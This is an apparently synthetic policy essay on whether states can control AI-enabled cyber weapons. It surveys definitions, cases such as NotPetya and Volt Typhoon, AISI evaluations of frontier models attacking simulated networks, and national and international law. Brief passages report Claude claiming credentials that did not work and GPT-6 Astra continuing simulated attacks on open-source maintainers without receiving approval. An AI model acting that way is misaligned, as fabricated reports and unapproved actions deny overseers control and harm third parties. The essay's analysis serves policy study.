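# Can governments control AI-enabled cyber weapons built by sovereign states?

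## What state-built cyber weapons are and why their control is in doubt

A cyber weapon is software or an AI system that a state builds or holds to disrupt, damage or gain hostile access to computer systems. Governments have used such weapons against a uranium enrichment plant, electricity grids and ministries, and have hit many private companies in the process. The United States Department of Defense confirmed in September 2018 that the country uses them. Several of the states with the most experience building them, including the United States, Russia and China, also have nuclear weapons, and no foreign court or police force can make such a state hand over its cyber weapons or stop developing them.

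For a long time, the best of these weapons were scarce because few people could make them. Specialists needed days or months to find an unknown flaw in well-made software and use it to get through a whole network. AI systems can now do much of that work by themselves, at least in tests, and hackers working for states have begun to use them in real intrusions. Lawyers, diplomats and engineers disagree about what governments can do in response. The most pessimistic answer is that governments can do nothing effective. How accurate that answer is depends partly on what counts as a cyber weapon and what control means.

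### The parts of a cyber weapon

A state-built cyber weapon usually starts from a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a system do something its owner did not allow. If the people who could fix the flaw do not know about it, it is a zero-day vulnerability. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. An attacker has access once inside a particular network, whether through an exploit, a stolen password or a bribed employee. The payload is the code that carries out the attacker's goal, such as wiping disks, stopping a pump or copying files.

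Trey Herr's framework for classifying malicious software, *PrEP*, lists similar components (a propagation method, one or more exploits, and a payload). It reserves the word "weapon" for a combination designed to create destructive physical or digital effects. *Cyber Weapons and Export Control* (Herr and Rosenzweig, 2015) identifies a weapon by its payload alone. The other components are essential to the weapon but also have ordinary commercial uses, so the paper recommends that lawmakers put different components under different legal regimes.

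The payload is a good way to distinguish a destructive cyber weapon from an espionage tool, which copies information and leaves the system running. Criminal malware may destroy data as thoroughly as a military tool, but its makers want money and are not state officials. State and criminal operations have become hard to tell apart from outside. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes state-affiliated groups that used criminal tools, and sometimes the criminals themselves, in 2025.

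The definition at the head of this section is wider than Herr's because it includes tools that only give hostile access. A state that has got into a network to spy can usually send a destructive payload down the same path later, so a rule that ignored access would not apply until damage was about to happen. However, the wider definition depends on purpose. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) criticise most existing definitions for concentrating on who the actor is or what the actor intends, when export rules and treaties need criteria that an official can apply to the tool. I think this criticism also applies to the wider definition, because an inspector often cannot work out a tool's purpose from its file, even though a court can often work out the purpose of an attack afterwards.

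Five objects show how much depends on the choice of definition.

Herr and Armbrust argue in *Milware Identification and Implications of State Authored Malicious Software* that exploits are not malicious in themselves, because taking control of a machine has no effect until somebody uses that control. An exploit stored by a military cyber command is therefore only a component under the payload test, although it counts as a weapon under the purpose test. An identical file is not a weapon under that second test if a company keeps it to check its clients' security.

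A self-spreading worm with a destructive payload is the easy case, a weapon on any definition.

When a state plants access in a power grid, its purpose is hard to establish. Diplomats call this pre-positioning, which Mraz defines as the covert placement of malware that signals possible disruption or coercion later. Nothing has broken yet, and the network may contain no destructive payload. The choice of target is often the best evidence of purpose, since a water utility, for example, holds few secrets worth years of effort to steal.

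An autonomous agent causes a different problem because one that a state built for attack would plainly be a weapon, yet a check against a list of components could find nothing. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes systems that would plan and carry out whole operations, with one module directing others that research the target, look for flaws and write code. Such an agent could start with no exploit or payload and make both during the operation.

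The last object is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, that can find zero-day vulnerabilities. Software makers can use it to find and repair the same flaws, so the model alone is not a cyber weapon. It becomes part of one when a state directs it to attack, which may require only connecting software, a set of instructions and the removal of the model's safeguards. Governments that limit the model therefore also restrict defenders. They could limit only the weapon, but it may exist only for the length of an operation.

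### Four cases

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. It had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and outside analysts estimate that it disabled about 1,000 of them. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

The NotPetya worm began spreading in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and within hours had crippled companies across the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military in February 2018, and Russia denied it. NotPetya spread partly by using EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency.

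Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024 those agencies reported that the group had held access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The networks belonged to organizations in communications, energy, transport and water, and the agencies judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies the charge. No physical damage is publicly known, so calling this access a weapon depends on the agencies' judgment of its purpose.

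In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and breached a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that its own model, Claude, had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. That makes it an AI-enabled cyber operation, in which an AI system chooses or carries out a substantial share of the steps. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to check the percentage. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

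### What AI has changed

The best public measurements of AI cyber capabilities come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

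A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, that no model had solved before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results alongside a longer trend in the length of tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded even that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them.

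The simulated networks were also easy targets. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Later results have weakened that reservation without removing it. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model it had rated that high. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the rating comes from OpenAI's own safety framework. A model can qualify by finding zero-day vulnerabilities in hardened systems and developing working exploits for them without help, or by devising and executing new kinds of attack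 on hardened targets. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports a perfect average score on individual exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with sensitive research to protect, which it had tried to make hard to attack. An American security firm helped build the network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, and nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful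 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This is a large change in eight months, though the test had gaps. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a configuration error let them start closer to the protected systems than the designers intended, one standard Windows protection was off, and there were still no human defenders. AISI nevertheless expects that the models can do more than it saw, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the NCSC was more careful. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security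 team. Help Net Security reports that he did think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks unaided.

AI models may be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at other cyber skills. In Irregular's evasion exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and its predecessor scored 51, a smaller gain than in other areas, though two models are a thin basis for a trend. The difference matters for judging what kind of weapon AI makes easier, because a quick, noisy attack can succeed even if defenders notice it, while an operation like Volt Typhoon is worth little once they do.

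### What is known about states' own programmes

Those measurements cover only commercial models. Governments do not publish comparable tests of the systems their militaries and intelligence services build, so most claims about state-built AI weapons are inferences, some much better supported than others.

There is direct evidence that state groups use AI tools. Anthropic disclosed one such campaign, and Microsoft said on 25 November 2026 that four groups linked to China and two linked to North Korea had adopted ARTEX, a free framework that lets AI agents plan and run intrusion tests. An unidentified developer had put it online only in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it. These are only the operations that somebody detected, and a state may well keep its better tools for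 targets where it most needs to avoid detection.

Some recent attacks are weaker evidence of state activity than they seem. In the autumn of 2026, the European Commission, a British government department and the Canadian government all reported attacks that involved AI. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that Canada did not identify its attackers and that its statement did not connect the intrusion with the other two. Such attacks could also come from criminals, who can download ARTEX as easily as an intelligence service can.

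In 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. They argued that existing AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, the independent pursuit of the final objective, and that the remaining problem was mostly joining the tools together reliably. They expected states to try because of the incentives. States could coerce an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. An agent that could retaliate after an enemy had killed or cut off a country's leaders might also deter attack, which could attract smaller powers that cannot afford a large nuclear force. This reasoning is plausible, but it explains why states might want such an agent and isn't evidence that any state is building one.

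A government that can get a frontier model from a company on its own territory, with the safeguards off, can probably do at least what commercial models did in AISI's tests. It also has advantages those models lacked, such as intelligence about its targets and staff who know how to avoid detection. States without a leading AI company can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AISI found in 2025 that these were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Haigh now cites a lag of 4 to 6 months and therefore expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. His forecast assumes that developers will keep releasing their strongest models openly.

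### Four senses of control

People who say that governments can or cannot control cyber weapons often mean different things by "control". They may mean preventing states from developing the weapons, or limiting their spread to other states and to criminals. They may also mean limiting use, so that a state keeps its weapons but does not attack targets such as hospitals or the systems that command nuclear forces. Some people mean only that somebody can establish which state carried out an attack and make it answer for it.

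These tasks require different kinds of knowledge. To prevent development, outsiders would have to know what happens inside a secret programme. To limit spread, a government needs to influence the suppliers of exploits, models or computers, which it may be able to do without seeing the finished weapon. Limits on use depend on an understanding of which acts are forbidden. Planted access complicates this too, because it is unclear whether a state that puts malware in a grid and leaves it there has used a weapon or merely holds one. Responsibility depends on attribution, which has a technical side (who did it) and a legal one (whether the act counts as an act of a state).

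Some limited rules on cyber weapons could work even if a broad treaty is unachievable. A June 2026 opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan argues that a comprehensive treaty on the nuclear model is out of reach because a digital weapon has no material to inspect, civilian and military uses overlap, private companies make the models, and negotiation takes years while models change every few months. It recommends a minimum set of rules instead. States would not build or release self-spreading software that nobody can easily stop, would protect advanced models from theft, would leave civilian infrastructure alone in peacetime, and would accept an independent body to investigate major attacks. These rules cover development, spread, use and responsibility, respectively.

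A state that intends to keep its promises to limit the use of cyber weapons could also break them if its own AI agent acts without approval. Socket reports that outside evaluators saw GPT-6 Astra attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software, and that it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting an answer.

### The argument that control is impossible

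The case for pessimism, in its strongest form, has five premises:

1. National law does not bind a foreign state's weapons programme, and states exempt their own programmes from laws that might otherwise apply.
2. International law restricts the use of cyber weapons but does not restrict building or holding them.
3. Nobody can enforce what international law forbids against a nuclear-armed state.
4. Voluntary norms and supply controls do not restrain the states that matter.
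5. Nobody could verify a treaty limit on cyber weapons.

Therefore governments cannot control AI-enabled cyber weapons built by sovereign states.

Each premise rules out an option that someone might turn to after the previous one fails. If a country's own laws cannot control a foreign arsenal, international law might. If international law does not prohibit possession, it might at least be used to punish misuse, but punishing a nuclear-armed state is dangerous. Governments could then ask for voluntary restraint or try to cut off supplies. If neither works, the remaining option is a new treaty, which states will hesitate to sign if they cannot tell whether their rivals are cheating.

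The argument may be weakest in its use of the word "control" in the conclusion. Even if the premise about possession is wholly true, it includes the claim that the law already limits use. The premise about verification is most convincing for a ban on development, since an inspector would have to find software that fits on a memory stick. It is less convincing for a ban on attacking hospitals, because a hospital notices when its systems go down, and the dispute is then about who was responsible. So all five premises could be roughly true while some kinds of control remain possible. The conclusion follows only if each premise is true in a strong form and "control" means the same thing throughout.

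States sometimes hold back even when no one can enforce a rule against them, so a lack of enforcement does not by itself mean a lack of restraint. They may fear retaliation, the loss of a valuable exploit once defenders have seen it, or damage to their own side. NotPetya, for example, spread back into Russia and struck the state oil company Rosneft. A government that expects its weapon to spread back has a reason to be cautious even without courts or inspectors, but this protects other countries only while the government continues to expect it.

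## What national law can and cannot reach

When a state builds a cyber weapon, its own laws and those of the country the weapon damages might restrain it. The builder's law can bind the soldiers, spies and contractors who do the work. The victim's courts can hear claims from people and companies the weapon harmed, but they normally have no power over a foreign government. Premise 1 rules out both possibilities. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) even places autonomous cyber weapons deployed by states "outside every existing framework". This is nearly true of laws about AI, but much less true of older laws on spying, military command and personal injury, which apply whether or not the tool contains AI.

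### Exemptions from AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems. Article 2(3), as reproduced in *Article 2* on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor that builds an attack agent for a defence ministry as well as the ministry itself.

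Because the Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, it still covers a system that a company sells to both a defence ministry and ordinary businesses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including assessing whether their models could help with cyberattacks. But these rules do not govern what a ministry does with a model once it has one.

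Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the drafters' reasons for the exemption. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters considered public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The exemption is therefore reassuring only to the extent that international law controls military AI effectively.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exception fits badly with earlier EU case law and that other laws may narrow it in practice, partly because national security and public security cannot be cleanly separated. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU privacy law applies when a government makes telecoms companies hand over data, even for national security. The court distinguished this from what a state's agencies do directly, without placing duties on a company. A cyber command that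 writes its own exploits is acting directly, so the argument is more useful to a company ordered to help than to anyone who wants to limit the weapon.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel were among the first to sign. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) has no such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The treaty therefore still places a weak condition on an intelligence service's use of a hacking tool, but may place none on a military command's use of an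 identical one.

American policy on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, says three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The directive does not apply to "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so an AI agent built to attack a power grid does not need these approvals, although a drone that picks its own targets may.

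The cyber exclusion was deliberate. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive's previous version also exempted cyber weapons. In 2026 a White House memorandum told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. In response, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for clearer definitions, including for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, but did not call for an end to the cyber exclusion. The Pentagon could end it without an act of Congress, since the directive is internal policy.

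### American checks on flaws and operations

An American agency that finds a zero-day vulnerability must report it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. The agency must also recommend either telling the software's maker or keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat informs other agencies with an interest within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object. If they object and talks fail, an interagency board decides, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus.

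The board includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and the CIA. Its members weigh the harm an attacker could do to people who rely on the software against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. They also consider how American companies and relations with allies would be affected if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. Every year, the board must review each flaw it has kept secret.

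So there is a real procedure, and it includes departments that have no use for exploits, but outsiders can see little of how it works. The government's first public figures show that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years and kept secret. The figures do not include the number still secret. Under the rules, an agreement with a foreign government or a private seller may also restrict disclosure. This could be a large gap, since governments buy exploits as well as make them.

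EternalBlue, the NSA exploit that later helped NotPetya spread, shows the damage a wrong decision about disclosing a flaw can do. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the exploit appeared online, but many organisations had not installed it when NotPetya struck in June. It is not public whether any interagency board ever reviewed the flaw.

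AI makes this procedure harder to apply. Its timetable was written for cases in which an agency discovers a flaw and then decides what to do with it. An agent of the kind Dubber and Lazar describe could find a flaw and use it within one operation, before anyone had submitted it for review. A government could set standing rules, such as forbidding its AI agents to exploit new flaws in medical equipment, but the published process was not designed around such rules.

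Section 394 of title 10 of the US Code gives the Secretary of Defense authority to prepare military cyber operations and, when authorised, conduct them. Since 2018 it has classed clandestine ones as traditional military activity, so they do not need the written finding that the president must sign for covert action. Congress's intelligence committees must also normally be told of a covert action before it begins.

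Section 395 requires written notice to Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Roughly, an operation is sensitive if it is intended to have an effect on a country or terrorist group with which American forces are not in open hostilities, and if it carries at least a medium risk of problems such as collateral damage, unwanted detection or political retaliation. If a unit plants access and leaves it unused, the requirement may not apply, because the definition covers only operations intended to have an effect.

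Section 396 explicitly covers cyber weapons. Every quarter, the Secretary must report the combined results of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended for use as weapons. The Secretary must also report the use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours. Congress based these requirements on a capability's intended purpose, which a military department can judge for its own tools more easily than a foreign inspector could.

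None of these notices gives Congress a veto, and notice of an operation can arrive after the damage is done. Committee members also cannot discuss classified operations in public. They can still refuse to fund the next operation or change the law, and a department that expects to explain an operation within two days has some reason to be careful beforehand.

### British ministers and judges

Britain relies more on prior approval. Its National Cyber Force, which GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the Ministry of Defence have jointly run since 2020, conducts offensive operations. Before an intelligence agency hacks equipment to obtain information under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must find the action necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must approve the warrant. In urgent cases, the judge reviews the warrant afterwards, within three working days.

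A minister can instead authorise a disruptive operation abroad under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, without a judge's prior approval. British law can therefore require a stricter check for copying files than for wiping them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the use of both powers afterwards, and a committee of parliamentarians takes evidence in secret. Britain also has its own process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and the default is to disclose them.

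Courts have occasionally narrowed these powers. In January 2021, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the High Court ruled that section 5 of the 1994 Act does not allow warrants so general that officers choose whose property to interfere with. That reasoning would make it harder to authorise an AI agent allowed to pick its own targets. However, section 5 mainly covers property in Britain, and an attack on a foreign network would usually need a different authorisation.

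People outside Britain may also be able to bring claims. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, describe *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights treated British interception of foreigners' messages as happening in Britain, so the claimants could complain under the European Convention on Human Rights even though they lived elsewhere. In that case, a court outside a nuclear-armed state reviewed part of that state's secret work. But the case concerned surveillance, and nobody has established that the court would treat a destructive attack the same way.

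### What is public about China and Russia

Since September 2021, China's published rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers may not disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker. Under the American process, an agency is asked to justify keeping a flaw from the company that could repair it, whereas the Chinese rules give the state early knowledge of flaws that companies have found. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in 2023 that these reports also reached a body under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

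China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they also do not cover an internal military system. The Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party controls, commands the armed forces, including their Cyberspace Force. China has published nothing comparable to sections 395 and 396.

A 1996 Russian law puts foreign intelligence under the president's direction and provides for some parliamentary control. No known published Russian rule requires agencies to consider disclosing a security flaw or to notify legislators of a cyber operation within a fixed time. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, is part of the armed forces' General Staff.

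Chinese and Russian hackers may also face limits, since a leader who fears losing control has good reason to require approval for an attack that might start a war. But outsiders cannot tell who must approve what, or whether anyone involved may object that an attack would harm hospitals. The evidence against the second half of premise 1 is therefore much stronger for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia, the two states they most often accuse of cyberattacks.

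### Suing a foreign state

If the law of the state that built the weapon doesn't help, the victim can sue in a court at home. The usual obstacle is state immunity, which, with some exceptions, bars one state's courts from trying another state. American and British judges have recently applied this rule to hacking cases and reached opposite results.

In 2018 the Democratic National Committee sued Russia in New York over the theft of its emails before the 2016 election. Russia's justice ministry replied that even an alleged "military attack" by its intelligence service fitted none of the exceptions to immunity in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (The Moscow Times, 2018). According to Lawfare, the ministry's statement also described purported benefits to the United States of granting immunity. That argument was shrewd, because the United States has a large hacking programme of its own and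 has much to lose if foreign courts start hearing such cases.

Judge John Koeltl dismissed the Democratic Party's lawsuit against Russia and the Trump campaign in July 2019. He called Russia the "primary wrongdoer" in the alleged scheme but held that it could not be sued (Fortune, 2019). He said that "the remedies for hostile actions by foreign governments are state actions", including sanctions (Wolfe, 2019, *U.S. judge tosses Democratic Party lawsuit against Trump campaign, Russia over election*).

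American law withdraws immunity for injury or loss in the United States caused by "the tortious act or omission" of a foreign state, but American courts require the entire tort, including the act that set it off, to happen on American soil. The exception therefore doesn't cover an officer's hack from Moscow, however much damage it does in Washington. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2019 and 2021 to create an exception for cyberattacks, but neither passed.

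British judges had to decide the same question about Bahrain. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini dissidents in Britain, say that from 2011 Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy, spyware that can copy files and switch on a computer's microphone and camera. Both say they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out. Bahrain claimed immunity and lost in the High Court in 2023 and the Court of Appeal in 2024. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against it, by three votes to two, in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* on 27 July 2026.

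Section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978 removes immunity for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The majority stressed the word "an" and held that one harmful act in the UK was enough, even if other acts took place abroad. Installing and running spyware on a computer in England was such an act. The person responsible did not have to be in the country. A European treaty on state immunity does require this, but the majority concluded that Parliament had deliberately left the requirement out of the Act.

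The majority wanted the rule to keep up with technology. It compared a bomb planted by foreign agents with an explosion caused by a drone controlled from abroad, and gave sabotage of the health service's computers as another example. It held that an act includes one done by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means". Those words should cover an AI agent that a foreign state launches into a British network, even if no officer chose each step.

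Lord Leggatt, in dissent, thought this confused an act with its effects. On his reading, a person typing in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and a camera coming on in London is an effect of that act. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, he also objected that no state practice supports an exception where the agent is outside the country. If he is right, Britain is now violating international law. The majority saw a reasonable legal basis for the British rule but did not decide whether customary international law contains such an exception.

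The ruling decided only the immunity question, and the courts assumed the facts to do so. The case has now returned to the High Court, where the claimants must prove that Bahrain did the hacking and that the hacking injured them. Section 5 also does not cover purely financial loss or the exposure of private information.

The exception would cover some of the cases in the previous section but not others. If a foreign state wrecked the centrifuges at a British plant, the owner would have a claim within the exception, and so might a patient hurt when a hospital's systems failed. A company that lost only data and sales would have more difficulty, because data is not obviously tangible property. Unused access to a water network, such as Volt Typhoon had in America, would normally give nobody a claim. Even where a state has no immunity, a claimant needs a recognised legal wrong, and building or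 storing the weapon abroad injures no one in Britain.

A person who wins a judgment against a foreign state may also be unable to collect the money. Anstis and colleagues report that in 2026 the High Court ruled for Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in London whose phones Saudi Arabia had infected with Pegasus spyware. He won about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and over £2.5 million for lost earnings. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case after losing its claim to immunity. British law generally protects a foreign state's property from seizure unless the state uses or intends to use it for commercial purposes, so a government with few commercial assets in Britain can often ignore the judgment.

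### Charging the officers

Prosecutors can charge the people who worked for the state instead of suing the state itself. In October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six GRU officers over attacks that included NotPetya, power cuts in Ukraine and disruption of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to the indictment, NotPetya alone cost three American victims, including a hospital group in Pennsylvania, nearly $1 billion.

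Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and none of the six is publicly known to have appeared in court. In April 2022 the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about them. The security firm Mandiant later attributed another Ukrainian power cut, in October 2022, to the same GRU unit. The charges did not stop the unit, though they may have had some effect that outsiders cannot see.

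An indictment is more likely to lead to a trial when the accused travels. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and sent him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Xu used mostly human methods of espionage, and his arrest depended on a careless trip to a country willing to extradite him. When accused officers stay at home, an indictment still limits where they can travel and gives the public a detailed account of what prosecutors think they did.

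AI may make individuals harder to prosecute in some cases. Nayak and colleagues argue that a state remains responsible for a system its own organs deploy, whether a person or a machine carried out a particular action, but that autonomy complicates the responsibility of individuals. An officer who orders an attack is still an obvious defendant, but it would be harder to prove that he intended the damage if his AI agent had entered a hospital network he never mentioned.

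### Oversight that outsiders cannot see

Courts in the victim's country can act only after the damage, if at all. The attacking state's own authorisation process can stop a weapon before anyone uses it, which is the best reply to the complaint that secret oversight is no control. The New York Times reported in 2009 that American officials had prepared an attack on Iraq's banking system in 2003 but dropped it, partly because they feared financial damage far beyond Iraq.

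The complaint is still reasonable. The officials who approve an operation work for the government that wants it, and nobody involved represents the foreign hospitals it could harm. Journalists learn of some abandoned operations, but nobody outside the government can count the dangerous ones that officials approved. A rival state cannot inspect the process, so it gets no assurance from it and will probably plan for the worst.

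Secrecy also distorts attempts to judge these systems from public evidence. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven documented operations on how well the state responsible understood its system and could predict, stop and audit it. All eleven fell short of the paper's standard. Volt Typhoon scored highest, at 0.66 against a threshold of 0.875 for targets with an 85 percent probability of being civilian. But the method gave the lowest mark wherever public reports were silent, so a programme with thorough but secret controls would look almost uncontrolled. The paper describes this scoring rule as a bias against its own negative finding, but low marks make that finding easier to reach.

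The proposal for legislatures is more useful than the score. It would require legislative authorisation before a state deploys an autonomous cyber weapon that may attack civilian targets, and any country could adopt the rule alone. In the United States, the government would have to ask Congress beforehand instead of telling it afterwards. A closed committee could vote on a class of weapons months before a crisis, without revealing a particular target. The rule would be a formality unless the legislature had the power to refuse the government. Foreign governments would still have to rely on the committee's own account of what it had approved.

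Advance approval is also a weaker safeguard when the weapon is an AI agent that chooses its own route, because a minister who approves an attack on one military network cannot predict its effects as reliably.

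## What international law says about using and possessing cyber weapons

International law consists mainly of treaties, which bind the states that join them, and custom, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law and binds nearly all of them. The EU's AI Act describes international law as a better framework for military AI than the Act itself. According to premise 2, international law restricts how states use cyber weapons but leaves them free to build and hold as many as they like. The premise is nearly right about possession. The restrictions on use are real but vaguer than they sound, and a few of them affect what a state may build.

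### Possession

In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had Nicaraguan ports mined. It justified this partly by claiming that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and showed aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice (1986), the United Nations court for disputes between states, called that claim irrelevant. It held that international law does not limit "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except through rules the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise".

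In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the same court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments cited the Nicaragua statement to argue that they could use any weapon that no rule forbids. Others replied that the statement was only about having weapons, not using them. The International Court of Justice (1996) did not need to settle this, because the nuclear-armed states that took part accepted, or at least did not dispute, that the law of war limited them. But it did explain that weapons become unlawful when states prohibit them, usually in a treaty about that kind of weapon, as they did with biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The judges found, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such.

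A treaty has since banned nuclear weapons outright, including possession. It came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, so it binds only countries that don't have nuclear weapons.

Neither treaty nor customary international law currently prohibits cyber weapons, according to *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, West Point. A state may therefore write exploits, store them for years and train an AI agent to attack foreign networks without breaking a rule on possession. This is the ordinary legal position of any new weapon, and it will not change until governments agree to something else.

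However, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, and some states argued in the nuclear weapons case that merely possessing such weapons was a threat. The judges thought this depended on the use of force a state had in mind. Signalling a readiness to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be unlawful, and their examples included threatening another country to make it follow a particular political path. By that reasoning, a government would break the law, before any attack, by letting a rival know that it would black out the rival's cities unless the rival abandoned an ally. A secret stockpile is hard to call a threat because it doesn't signal a readiness to use force.

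### From sovereignty to armed attack

Most governments that have spoken on the subject agree that existing international law applies to cyber operations, but far fewer have explained how. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states have published positions, which is fewer than one in five UN members. The African Union and the EU have also each adopted a common position.

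Lawyers fill the gap with the Tallinn Manual, a set of rules and commentary that an international group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. The first edition appeared in 2013 and a much broader one, Tallinn 2.0, in 2017. The centre's page, NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, says the manual represents only its authors' views. It is not NATO doctrine, although people often describe it that way.

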